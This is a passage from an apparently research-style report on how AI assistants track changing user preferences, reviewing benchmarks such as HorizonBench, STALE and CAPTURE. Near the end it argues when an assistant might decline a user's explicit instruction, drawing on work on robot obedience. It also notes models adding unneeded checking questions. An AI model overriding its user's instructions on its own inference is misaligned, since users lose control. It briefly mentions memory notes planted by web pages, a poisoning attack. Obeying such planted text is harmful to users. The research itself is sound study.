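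In simulations, their model used this clue to estimate both movement and noise, and it learned faster when movement was high and slower when noise was high. They then disabled one half of the model at a time. A learner that treated noise as small and constant attributed extra noise to movement, so it sped up when it should have slowed down. A learner that couldn't represent movement made the opposite mistake. The first mistake matters for systems that learn how fast things move but take the noise as given, such as the volatile Kalman filter in Piray and Daw (2020), *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*.

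Experiments on animals fit this account. When a cue has brought food only half the time, animals take longer to give up on it after the food stops than when it has always brought food, because they have learned that one missing reward means little. But when rats had come to expect a shock after a tone, a few surprising omissions made them learn faster about a later change in the shock. By the same reasoning, three odd choices should change an assistant's model of a person less if that person has always been erratic than if they have been steady for months.

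Piray and Daw also suggest that anxious people underestimate noise, and so treat bad luck as a sign that the world has changed. In one study of 122 people, the more anxious participants were quicker to switch after a loss. A smaller study found no significant overall effect of anxiety on learning speed. Most of the experiments Piray and Daw re-examined had not varied movement and noise separately. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* varies both, in a game where players move a bucket to catch coins dropped by an invisible bird.

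Autocorrelation is a weak clue in a record as short as Maya's. In the order given above, neighbouring picks match 14 times out of 29, and a random shuffle of the same picks would produce about 15 matches, so autocorrelation shows no sign of the change even though her rate fell from 80 to 30 per cent. With yes-or-no choices, the rate alone also determines how variable the outcomes are, so nobody can adjust the noise independently, a drawback Piray and Daw note in experiments with binary rewards. Ratings or edits to length would give the assistant more information.

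It can also estimate noise separately by repeating questions, as the kidney studies did. It could use data from other users to estimate how fast preferences typically move. Min and Russo similarly suggest that companies running thousands of online experiments could use past ones to estimate how quickly conditions change.

Surprise-driven systems make only part of this correction. *PEARL* compares each error with the user's own average, which helps with people who are always hard to predict. But the latest error makes up 70 per cent of the new average, and the system restores uncertainty after about 40 per cent of interactions. This trigger is so sensitive that noise probably sets it off in many of those cases.

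### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The Kalman filter attributes every error to uncertainty, movement or noise. It has no term for a model that leaves out something the person cares about, so a missing feature will look like one of those three. If Maya answers ten questions at work and then ten at home, her consecutive choices will be alike and her preferences will seem to be moving. If she changes place after every question, her consecutive choices will differ and she will seem noisy. A learner that separates movement from noise perfectly would still misread her, because its model leaves out where she is.

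Suppose she picks the brief answer 90 per cent of the time at work and 10 per cent at home, in blocks of ten questions, and the assistant doesn't record the place. It discounts older choices with γ = 0.8, which gives it a memory of about five choices. By the end of a block at work, its estimate of how often she picks the brief answer will average about 82 per cent. It will then typically predict the wrong answer for the first three questions at home. The same happens when she goes back to work, and the delay doesn't get shorter however many blocks it sees.

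This mistake is hard to notice because discounting seems to help. It predicts about 66 per cent of her choices correctly, while weighting all her choices equally would predict only 50 per cent. An engineer comparing those figures could easily conclude that Maya's preferences keep changing. A model that recorded the place and kept all the evidence would reach 90 per cent. If she changed place after every question, the discounted model would do worse than coin tossing, because the latest choice would always come from the other place. Min and Russo recommend treating predictable differences, such as those between day and night, as part of the context rather than as change over time.

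The opposite mistake is to pool evidence from before and after a real change. Say Maya wanted 200-word answers for 20 questions, started a new job, and has wanted 600-word answers for the 20 questions since. The pooled estimate is 400 words, which doesn't match what she wanted in either period. After 100 questions in the new job, the estimate will still be about 67 words short. That error shrinks over time if her preference stays the same, whereas the discounted model's errors return whenever she changes place.

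An assistant can limit the damage by giving old choices less weight in its current estimate while keeping a record of them. If it keeps only its latest estimate, it can't recognize that an earlier pattern has returned.

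## How well current assistants track a changing user

Maya's assistant is probably a language model, with no discount factor that anyone can look up. Researchers test how such a model weighs old evidence against new by inventing a user, changing one of the user's preferences on a known date, and checking whether the model follows the old preference or the new one.

### A life event and five replies

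Li and colleagues built HorizonBench this way, with 360 simulated users who each talk to an assistant for six months. A history averages about 4,300 turns, roughly the length of a 400-page book. When a life event changes some of a user's preferences, the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preferences.

One of these users, a restaurant owner called Mei Ling Chen, at first likes to be encouraged with stories. After several life events, including a restaurant fire, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model under test has to choose among five replies, including a story, a three-step plan, and three in other styles. All five suit the moment, so only her history shows which she would want.

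Of the 4,245 questions like this, 59 per cent concern a preference that has changed. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 25 models, with 52.8 per cent correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2 per cent and GPT-5 only 13.5, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When the models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the reply that matched the outdated preference 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. Accuracy was also 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. All 25 models showed both patterns.

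The patterns are consistent but small. The models averaged 25.1 per cent accuracy on changed preferences and 27.9 per cent on unchanged ones, so most of their failures can't come from missing a change. The outdated reply drew about 3 more errors per 100 questions about changed preferences than chance would produce. This excess was concentrated in the histories written by OpenAI's o3, where the outdated reply accounted for 38.2 per cent of errors, compared with 25.7 per cent in those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6 per cent in those by Gemini 3 Flash. The Claude and Gemini histories supplied more than three-quarters of the questions, and their average is close to the 25 per cent expected by chance. That figure assumes a model that hadn't read the history would be equally likely to choose any of the four wrong replies.

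The way Li and colleagues selected the questions lowered the scores considerably. They gave 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the history and kept only the 9.4 per cent that all five got wrong. This removes questions that a model could answer from the replies alone, but it also favours questions whose correct reply looks unattractive, which is how GPT-5 could score 15.4 per cent even on unchanged preferences. When the researchers also accepted questions that only three or four of the models had got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The 52.8 per cent score is therefore not an estimate of how often an assistant would suit a real user.

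Unclear questions do not fully explain the models' low scores. The 25 models averaged only 29.9 per cent even on the 42 questions where three human annotators had all inferred the intended new preference from the life event.

More surprisingly, the models seemed to make little use of repetition. In about two-thirds of the histories, the user expressed the new preference more often than the old one, because later conversations reflected it, so even counting past statements would favour the new preference. Yet in o3's histories, the models averaged 20.8 per cent when the new preference was more frequent and 34.4 per cent when the old one was. The same pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's histories but not in Gemini 3 Flash's.

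### What one added sentence changes

A model might fail these questions because it can't find the relevant conversations among thousands of turns. To check, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either of the two much newer models they tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0 per cent on the short histories and 28.5 per cent on the full ones, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0 and 63.5 per cent.

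The researchers then had the user state what had changed, in one sentence added to the life-event conversation. GPT-6 Astra gained 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon gained 11. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words between the sentence and a reply.

This small experiment is better evidence of a failure to update than the results from all 25 models. On the short histories, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated reply for 76 of the 200 questions, just over half of its errors. Gemini 4 Argon chose it for 47, also more than half of its errors. Both shares are far above 25 per cent. But GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong after the user had stated the change outright, so a failure to infer the change can't explain all of its errors. The replies themselves may account for some of them. When the same two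 models read single replies and named the style each one expressed, they agreed with the official label only about 82 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear whether the models should have inferred the change. In the survey that Li and colleagues used to set up their simulator, fewer than one in five life events were followed by large changes in several preferences. An assistant that keeps telling stories after hearing about a fire will therefore usually be right about a real person. Preferences change much more often in HorizonBench, and the models can't ask about them.

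Models did worse when they received notes or search results instead of the full conversations. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each wrote up to 400 words of notes from the short histories, after being told to record any preference that had changed and why. They scored 21.5 and 42.0 per cent when answering from those notes. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 10 points on changed preferences when it received the ten turns that a keyword search ranked highest instead of the full history. The search found the life-event conversation for 18.5 per cent of questions, whereas ten random turns would have included it for 22.1 per cent. Keyword search relies on shared words, and a conversation about a fire has few in common with a request for encouragement.

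### Outdated facts

*STALE* tests changes that are easier to infer, and most of its examples concern a user's circumstances. In one of its 400 scenarios, a user enjoys cycling to work and later mentions having broken a leg. Three requests then test what the assistant has understood:

- a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work
- a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for a bike the user rides every day
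- a neutral request, such as a commuting plan for the week

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2 per cent overall, among the models that *STALE* tested without added memory software. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) later tested Claude Sonnet 5, which drafted answers from short excerpts selected by a search. They also built a system that checks each draft before the user sees it. The system lists what has changed about the user, checks whether the draft still depends on what was true before each change, and rewrites the draft if so.

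| System (per cent correct) | Direct question | Request assumes old fact | Neutral request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, drafts only | 45.3 | 17.0 | 56.3 | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, drafts checked | 71.5 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |

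The middle column has the lowest scores for every model working without help. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually knew that the cycling had stopped when somebody asked, but it usually wrote the maintenance plan anyway. CUPMem, a memory system that the *STALE* researchers built, decides which old notes are out of date as soon as new information arrives. GPT-4o mini scored only 8.7 per cent without it. (The Claude rows used a different automated judge from the others, so small differences between the two groups mean little.)

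By this report's definitions, a broken leg doesn't change a preference. The user would cycle again once it healed, so an assistant that deleted "likes cycling" could pass the test despite being wrong about the user. Some of the expected inferences are also bold. In another scenario, the model is expected to infer from a bark scorpion in a user's boot that the user has left Portland.

The larger weakness is that every scenario contains a real change, so a model that treated every old note as outdated would do very well on the direct questions. Sun and He therefore ran their system on 237 cases in which nothing had changed. An earlier version wrongly judged valid facts outdated in 5 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of case. The newer one did so in 0 to 5 per cent and still detected 87.5 per cent of real changes. But it rewrote about 80 per cent of its answers in the unchanged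 cases, mostly to add a question checking that something was still true, and the automated judges rated most of those questions unnecessary. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3 per cent of those answers and scored 72.3 per cent on *STALE*, barely lower. An assistant can apparently avoid most of the needless questions without losing much accuracy, at least with simulated users.

### Old and new preferences in the same memory

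When a user states the new preference, a capable model does much better. One of the five tasks in *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a conversation in which the user updates, reverses or replaces a preference, then asks for something that depends on it. Given the whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly in 77.7 per cent of cases and followed the outdated preference in 16.3 per cent. The much smaller Qwen3-8B answered correctly in 27.8 per cent of cases and followed the outdated preference in more than half.

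Memory software often made this worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell to 56.9 per cent with Mem0 and 51.4 per cent with LightMem. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that retrieving outdated preferences was part of the problem. With Mem0, the model was right 53 per cent of the time when the software retrieved only the updated preference, but 26 per cent when it retrieved both the old and new ones. LightMem retrieved only the old preference in 71 per cent of cases, leaving the model without the updated one.

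When the researchers followed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers with "Are you sure?", its accuracy on this task fell in all four set-ups. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in *EvoMemState* and found that an instruction to reconsider the memories slightly lowered accuracy for most memory systems, even when all the relevant memories were available.

### Recognising a good response and writing one

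Assistants mostly have to write replies, which is harder than choosing among given ones. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, published in October 2026, compares the two tasks using simulated users whose preferences can be in three states. A preference is *established* if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, *uncertain* if the evidence has become ambiguous, and *revised* if newer evidence has replaced it. For example, a user's preference for savoury food is established when she says she likes it, becomes uncertain when she mentions exploring the local bakeries, and is revised when she says she has come to enjoy something sweet.

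A response can act on the preference, ask for information, check whether the preference still holds, hedge between options, or adjust to the new evidence. The researchers asked people which of these strategies they preferred when a preference was established, uncertain or revised, and used the answers to decide which were acceptable. Only acting on the preference was acceptable when it was established. Asking, checking and hedging were acceptable when it was uncertain, and every strategy except simply acting on it was acceptable when it had been revised.

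The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and four smaller open-weight models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-8B. The averages for all eight were as follows:

| State of the preference | Acceptable choice from four replies | Acceptable reply when writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3 per cent | 83.1 per cent |
| Uncertain | 82.4 per cent | 36.9 per cent |
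| Revised | 83.5 per cent | 47.9 per cent |

Two of the four replies were always acceptable, so guessing would score 50 per cent in the middle column, and the gap between the columns is somewhat smaller than it looks. But the scores in the right-hand column are worse than they look, because a model that picked one of the five strategies at random would score 60 per cent when a preference was uncertain and 80 per cent when it had been revised. The models scored lower because they tended to act on the preference, which was the main strategy in 59 per cent of their free replies when it was uncertain and 52 per cent when it had been revised. GPT-5.4 had the best scores in both states, with 62 and 68 per cent.

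The models could carry out the other strategies, since they used whichever one the researchers specified 95 per cent of the time. Serving the old preference because of outdated information was the most common kind of failure after a revision, but human annotators attributed only about a quarter of those failures to it.

Better prompts mostly replaced some errors with others. Worked examples raised the rate of acceptable replies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones, because the models became more cautious overall. MemSyco-Bench found a similar trade-off. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to be careful with memories helped when the memories conflicted with the evidence, but lowered its score by 13 to 21 points when it should have used them.

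Training worked better. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded good final replies, raised the share of acceptable strategies from 48.0 to 55.5 per cent. In the four open-weight models, a simple classifier could identify the state of the preference from the model's internal activations 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Another could identify which strategy the model was about to use. The two signals were almost unrelated, which suggests that the models had information about the preference but that it had little influence on their replies. Adding a reward for matching the internal strategy signal to what people preferred in each state raised the share of acceptable strategies further, to 65.5 per cent. The gain carried over to users unlike those in training, although the same pipeline had generated both groups. Simulated users accepted only 48.0 per cent of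 replies after the added reward, up from 43.5 per cent before it.

Newer models show the same gap on a related problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on pairs of cases in which the user had the same preference and made the same request. Only the user's situation differed. A good answer would follow the preference in one situation and set it aside in the other. Claude Opus 5 chose suitable replies in both situations for 66.4 per cent of 1,227 pairs, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 57.9 per cent. When the models wrote their own answers, Claude Opus 5 gave suitable ones in both situations for only 9.3 per cent of the pairs that the researchers could score, and GPT-6 Astra for 17.9 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with 18.3 per cent. All eight models usually followed the preference in both situations.

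In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when picking from a list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. The automated judge marked the written answer as a failure, though some coffee drinkers would welcome the advice.

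This habit matters for diagnosis because it produces wrong predictions about someone whose stored preference is correct. If Maya likes brief answers but needs a full one for a tax form, her assistant will send a brief one and she will reject it. The assistant may then conclude that she has changed or that its note about her was wrong, when the note was correct but didn't apply to the tax form.

### Notes that were never true

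These tests cover outdated memories thoroughly but barely cover incorrect ones. In HorizonBench, *STALE* and the updated-preference task of MemSyco-Bench, the old information was always true when the user gave it. Hossain and colleagues point out that HorizonBench has changing preferences but no contaminated memories. Its unchanged questions penalise a model that treats every preference as changed, but the right response to them is to keep the old belief, so they don't test whether the model can recognise a belief that was false from the start.

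*Remembered as Brief* (2026) is a rare exception. It holds a question and the saved facts fixed and changes one line of the assistant's memory, such as a note that the user prefers short, simple answers. In some versions the user stated this preference, while in others the assistant inferred it from a passing remark, or a web page that the user had asked it to summarise planted the note. The researchers then check whether the answer omits important information, for instance about a choice of life insurance. This measures the harm that a false note can do, but not whether an assistant would notice the note was false, because nothing the user does contradicts it.

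Scoring only the next reply also doesn't show whether a model can tell a changed user from one it misread. Suppose Maya has rejected three brief answers in a row. She should get a longer one in either case, but the diagnosis affects which other notes in her profile the assistant should trust. If the note about brevity came from her manager's pasted message, every other note from that message is suspect too. If she changed after starting a new job, her older notes were accurate, and the ones unrelated to work probably still are. A test could give a model both histories, each ending with the same three rejections, and ask which other notes it would still rely on.

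Some gaps in testing are closing. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, said that no preference benchmark gave an assistant credit for rightly declining to apply a preference it once held. Lu and colleagues now test a similar case, in which a preference is still valid but doesn't fit the situation. *UserToolBench* (2026) tests whether models choose the right actions for a user whose profile they can't see, and it includes ten changing profiles. GLM-5 got 48.6 per cent of the action sequences exactly right, DeepSeek V4 Pro 37.9 and GPT-5.4 30.1. *UserToolBench* says it doesn't yet cover uncertain reversals or context-specific exceptions at scale.

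The simulated users are also more consistent than real ones. They usually contradict an earlier statement only when the researchers have planned a change, so a model does well by treating every contradiction as a change. Real people often contradict themselves when nothing has changed. An assistant trained to score well on these tests could learn to rewrite Maya's profile each time she clicks on the other answer.

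## What the assistant should do under each diagnosis

The diagnosis determines how the assistant should revise its model of Maya and whether it should review what it has already done for her.

| Diagnosis | The old note | Other notes | Past actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preference changed | Keep it, with an end date | Hold related preferences less firmly | Let them stand |
| The model was wrong | Mark it as never true | Recheck everything inferred from it | Review them |
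| Her preference depends on context | Add the condition | Keep those that fit the condition | Review those outside the condition |
| Her answers are noisy | Leave it alone | Leave them alone | Let them stand |

### Updating, correcting, narrowing and waiting

Suppose Maya started a new job in March and has wanted fuller answers ever since. The assistant should put an end date on its note about brevity and keep the note. She may go back to her old job, and a wrong diagnosis is much easier to reverse if the old note still exists. (If Maya tells the assistant to delete the note, it should. Hossain and colleagues let users see, change and delete every belief in their memory system.)

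The change may also extend to related preferences. If Maya used to like short meeting notes, the assistant should now be less sure that she still does, but it shouldn't assume she wants longer ones until it has some evidence. The brief emails it drafted in January were right at the time, so it doesn't need to redo them. It should still check for old decisions that remain in effect, such as a setting that keeps her weekly digest short.

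If Maya sat in the aisle on six flights because the window seats had sold out, the assistant should not add an end date to its record that she likes aisle seats, because "liked aisle seats until June" is as false as "likes aisle seats". An assistant that records its own errors as changes will also overestimate how often Maya's preferences change, and will then need fewer unexpected choices to conclude that they have changed again.

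The correction therefore has to apply from the first flight onward and cover whatever the assistant inferred from the false note. For example, it may have inferred that she likes to get up often and started choosing seats near the toilets. The assistant should also review its past actions, because the aisle seat it booked for August was wrong from the start and the airline may still exchange it.

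The assistant also needs to widen its model, or it will draw the same false conclusion from the next sold-out flight. For seats, that means recording which ones were available. Being less certain is not enough. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that even methods that track uncertainty fail when the person's real objective is missing from the model, because they estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. If the assistant can explain Maya's seats only by a preference for the aisle or the window, it can be completely unsure which she prefers and still never consider that she took what was left.

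Tests of memory systems don't always separate this kind of correction from an update. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 real conversations with chatbots to test, among other things, whether models can retain, add or modify memories correctly. Even the strongest models reached a ceiling on this task. "Modify" here means replacing outdated information, but another part of the benchmark covers information that was never true, such as the details a middle-aged professional gave while playing the part of a student. Those details don't belong anywhere on the professional's CV, even under earlier education.

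If Maya wants brief answers about work and long ones about her radios, the assistant should narrow "prefers brief answers" to "prefers brief answers about work". The note was too broad from the start, so narrowing it also corrects a model error. But most of what the assistant inferred from the note about her work still holds.

An assistant can easily narrow the wrong belief about a user. In an example from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user says they have got into jasmine tea, later buys some as a birthday present for their sister, and then asks what to buy for themselves. The correct response, according to the answer key, is to suggest something completely new. But the present shows only that the sister likes jasmine tea, and the user's earlier statement is still good evidence about the user. *HabitusMem* accepts that a faithful memory can contain both facts.

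The assistant may also ignore a condition it has stored, as *HabitusMem* found with explicit labels on stored beliefs. The consequences are more serious when the assistant can act. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested seven leading models in 105 scenarios from professional life and found that remembered traits such as impatience affected the models' actions where those traits were irrelevant. Maya may be impatient with recipes, but she would not want her assistant to skip the backup before it merges her employer's customer lists.

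If the surprising choices look like noise, the assistant should wait but still record them, because a fourth or fifth may show that they weren't noise. Meanwhile, it can show Maya both versions more often, which gives her something suitable each time and gives the assistant more evidence. It shouldn't wait when a single mistake could be serious. If Maya turns down a dish because "nuts don't agree with me", the assistant should leave nuts out of the next suggestion even if it suspects she was joking.

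### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant has ruled out noise and two explanations remain. If Maya has changed and now wants detail about everything, the assistant can overwrite the note. If the note was too broad and she has always wanted detail about radios, the assistant can narrow it.

We can measure how much each choice annoys Maya in unsuitable answers. If the assistant overwrites a note that was merely too broad, she gets 6 unwanted long answers about work before it recovers. If it narrows the note when she has really changed, she gets 4 unwanted brief ones. The right repair causes no annoyance. Asking her is as annoying as one unsuitable answer, and her reply is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

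If p is the probability that she has changed, the expected costs are:

- **Overwrite:** 6(1 − p)
- **Narrow:** 4p
- **Ask, then follow her answer:** 1 + 0.1 × [4p + 6(1 − p)] = 1.6 − 0.2p

Narrowing has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.38, and overwriting has the lowest when p is above about 0.76. Between those values, the assistant should ask. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from narrowing to overwriting at p = 0.6, where either repair has an expected loss of 2.4. Asking at that point lowers the expected loss to 1.48.

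Asking Maya would not always help, even if it caused her no trouble. One reply in ten is wrong, so if p is below about 0.14 or above about 0.93, the assistant should make the repair that fits the more likely explanation, whatever she answers.

The range in which asking is best depends heavily on the numbers:

| What changes in the example | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 and 0.76 |
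| Both wrong repairs cost ten times as much | 0.17 and 0.91 |
| Both wrong repairs cost half as much | Never |
| Wrongly overwriting costs 2, because it is easy to undo | 0.32 and 0.36 |
| Wrongly overwriting costs 20, because it destroys the old record | 0.54 and 0.92 |
| Her reply is wrong 20 per cent of the time | 0.50 and 0.68 |
| Her reply is wrong 30 per cent of the time | Never |

The two rows on overwriting give another reason to keep old notes. If the assistant can easily restore what it replaced, it rarely needs to ask and can overwrite the note when p is only 0.36. If overwriting destroys the record, the assistant needs to be about 92 per cent sure before overwriting without asking.

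How sure the assistant needs to be before it acts depends on how easily the action can be undone. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that Maya has lost interest in running. That is enough to stop suggesting training plans, which it can resume at any time, but not to cancel her place in a sold-out marathon, which she might not be able to get back.

The same calculation applies to the two records that favoured different diagnoses. In the record where Maya's questions moved from work to radios, a fixed preference that depends on subject was still about 100 times as probable as a change after correcting for the search. This puts p near 0.01, so the assistant should narrow the note without asking. The evenly split record favoured a change by about 6 to 1 when the date was unknown. With even starting odds, p is about 0.86 and the assistant should overwrite the note. If the assistant initially considered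 a dependence on subject three times as likely as a change, the odds fall to 2 to 1, p is about 0.67, and it should ask. Whether it should ask in this case therefore depends on the starting odds, which nobody has measured well.

How much a question burdens someone also depends on the person and the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the wish to be asked as a separate preference that an assistant has to learn and that can change. Someone may let an assistant act alone at work but want to approve every message it sends to family. After an assistant sends a message too early, its user may want to approve similar messages from then on.

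The benchmark follows four simulated users for four months. Each has 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, specified separately for work and personal life, and 18 of the 56 preferences differ between the two. The users are based on television characters, so this proportion is not an estimate for real people. Most of the memory systems tested did no better than having no memory. Notes kept in files helped the assistants choose the right behaviour, but the assistants then applied preferences in the wrong context. For Maya, this could mean more questions at work because she had wanted them at home.

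### What people choose when a preference is in doubt

The example assumed how annoying a question is. The human study in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* offers some evidence about when people want to be asked. It covered 500 dialogues in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian. Three annotators read each dialogue and chose their preferred reply from several with different strategies, for about 1,500 choices in total.

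| Strategy of the preferred reply | Established preference | Uncertain preference | Revised preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the stored preference | 90.4 per cent | 8.5 per cent | 6.2 per cent |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4 per cent | 27.0 per cent | 20.0 per cent |
| Check that the preference still holds | 2.0 per cent | 28.4 per cent | 24.6 per cent |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0 per cent | 26.6 per cent | 23.0 per cent |
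| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 26.2 per cent |

Annotators clearly rejected acting on a doubtful preference and asking about a clear one. Their other choices were spread too evenly to give much guidance. They may have disagreed about the best strategy, or they may have found several replies equally good and picked one for its wording. In the last column, surprisingly, nearly 45 per cent of choices went to a reply that asked or checked something, and only 26 per cent to one that simply adjusted, even though newer evidence had already replaced the old preference. The decision example implies asking less often, since a clear revision makes p high.

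The annotators were reading someone else's conversation, so they had no reason to mind a question that the real user might have heard three times that month. The study also had no category for a preference that the user never held. A user who was wrongly assigned a preference may want the assistant to admit the mistake or say what else it inferred from that preference, and none of the five strategies does either.

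### Six ways to handle a contradiction

CAPTURE, the memory system by Hossain and colleagues, decides when to wait and when to ask. If Maya says something that contradicts a stored belief, a trained component assigns a probability to each of six actions: keep, add, narrow, revise, quarantine or ask.

One way to wait is to quarantine the new claim. The system stores it where it can't affect any answer, and drops it after about 14 days unless further evidence supports it. This also gives some protection against text that an outsider has planted in the assistant's memory, which is the danger the researchers mainly had in mind.

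The system sorts its beliefs about a user into three layers, which lose confidence at different speeds. The *stable* layer holds values and other lasting traits, the *contextual* layer holds preferences tied to a project or setting, and the *transient* layer holds the goals of one session. Leaving aside a learned adjustment, a belief without fresh support loses half its confidence in about 69 days in the stable layer, a week in the contextual layer and a day and a half in the transient layer. The system overwrites a stable belief only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in the same session, so one irritable remark from Maya can't overwrite a stable belief about her. But a week may be too short for contextual preferences. If Maya wants tables in her quarterly reports, the system will have lost almost all confidence in that preference by the time the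 next report is due.

Hossain and colleagues also prove when a question is worth asking. They express its cost as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision, and assume that both wrong decisions cost the same. Asking then pays if

cost of the question + chance of a wrong answer < chance of deciding wrongly without asking

Their proof is about whether a claim is the user's own, but the same arithmetic applies to Maya. If both wrong repairs cost 5 and a question costs 1, the left side is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the assistant should ask whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7. Costs of 6 and 4 shift that range to 0.38 to 0.76. The researchers estimated the cost of delaying an answer by one turn at 0.094 and the error rate of simulated replies at 0.08. Together, these would justify a question whenever the chance of a mistake exceeded about 17 per cent. They warn that their estimate of the delay isn't in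 the same units as the cost in the theorem, so this is only an illustration.

CAPTURE uses a different condition when it runs. It asks a question if its probabilities are spread widely enough over the six actions, as measured by their *entropy*, which is 0 if one action is certain and 1.79 if all six are equally likely. The threshold is 1.24, chosen to allow at most one question in 12 interactions. An even split between narrowing and revising has an entropy of only 0.69, so CAPTURE would pick one without asking, even though asking is the better choice in the decision example. The rule also ignores stakes, so it would ask no more readily about a possible allergy than about emoji. A better rule would compare expected losses, although somebody would have to estimate them.

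In the main test, on 480 simulated episodes not used in training, an automated judge preferred CAPTURE's answers to those of an assistant without personalisation 71.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 66.1 per cent for a memory that overwrites whatever a new statement contradicts, and 69.3 per cent for a simpler network trained on the same labelled examples as CAPTURE. So much of the improvement came from the examples, and less from the layers and the rest of the design.

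The comparison with a memory that favours recent statements is more relevant to diagnosis. That memory followed 85.7 per cent of real changes, slightly more than CAPTURE's 83.5 per cent. But it accepted 41.2 per cent of remarks that weren't changes, such as sarcasm and typing errors, while CAPTURE accepted 8.9 per cent. For Maya, catching two more real changes in a hundred would hardly make up for accepting so many false ones.

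CAPTURE seldom confused the two repairs in the decision example. It revised about 9 per cent of the beliefs it should have narrowed and narrowed about 10 per cent of those it should have revised. Asking questions helped modestly. The share of real changes it followed fell by 3.6 points without questions and by 5.4 points without the separate layers. On HorizonBench, which another team built and where CAPTURE could not ask questions, it was no better at revising beliefs than the memory that favours recent statements (0.78 against 0.79), but it was clearly better at resolving contradictions (0.72 against 0.58).

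The researchers also collected histories from 40 people, who each used a plain assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After every session, participants labelled each preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. These labels correspond closely to the diagnoses in this report, and their frequencies would give an assistant realistic starting odds, but Hossain and colleagues do not report the frequencies. They used the labels to score systems on a replay of the histories, in which CAPTURE's answers beat the unpersonalised ones 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.0 per cent for the memory that overwrites. During the replay, the software answered CAPTURE's questions from the participant's own labels, so the answers were always right, whereas real users would be less reliable.

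None of the six actions distinguishes a belief that has expired from one that was never true. CAPTURE does record which beliefs support or contradict each other, and an assistant could follow those links to recheck what it had inferred from a false belief. The assistant would also need to record which actions it took because of each belief.

### When Maya's instruction contradicts the model

Suppose Maya asks for the full version of an answer, and the assistant is nearly certain that she prefers brief ones. She may have changed, the assistant's model of her may be wrong, or she may have tapped the wrong button. The assistant should hesitate to do as she says only if she tapped the wrong button, so its willingness to obey depends on how much it trusts its model.

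For example, suppose the model gives a 1 per cent chance that Maya wants a full answer, and that she asks for the opposite of what she wants 2 per cent of the time. When she asks for the full version, the assistant will calculate a 67 per cent chance that she made a slip. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the model is wrong about her, in which case she would want the full version half the time, the chance of a slip drops to about 25 per cent, so a modest doubt about the model is enough to reverse the conclusion.

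*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem mathematically, using a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers from the orders what the person wants and does what it calculates to be best. If its model covers everything the person might care about, the ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that simply obeys. It does better if the person makes mistakes, because it can sometimes tell that an order doesn't serve the person's own aims.

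This advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. They treated sensible orders as mistakes because their models left out the reasons for them. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient, and these robots still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues conclude that too many features are much safer than too few. An assistant with only 30 of Maya's choices to learn from has less freedom to add features, but it could at least follow her instructions while it learns which features matter.

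"Should Robots be Obedient?" proposes a test for missing features. The robot starts by obeying a fixed number of orders, ten in the paper's simulations. For each order, it fits its model to that order alone and checks whether the fitted model would choose the ordered action. A single order is easy to explain, so a model with all the right features should nearly always pass. If the model often fails, the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features did better with this test than without it.

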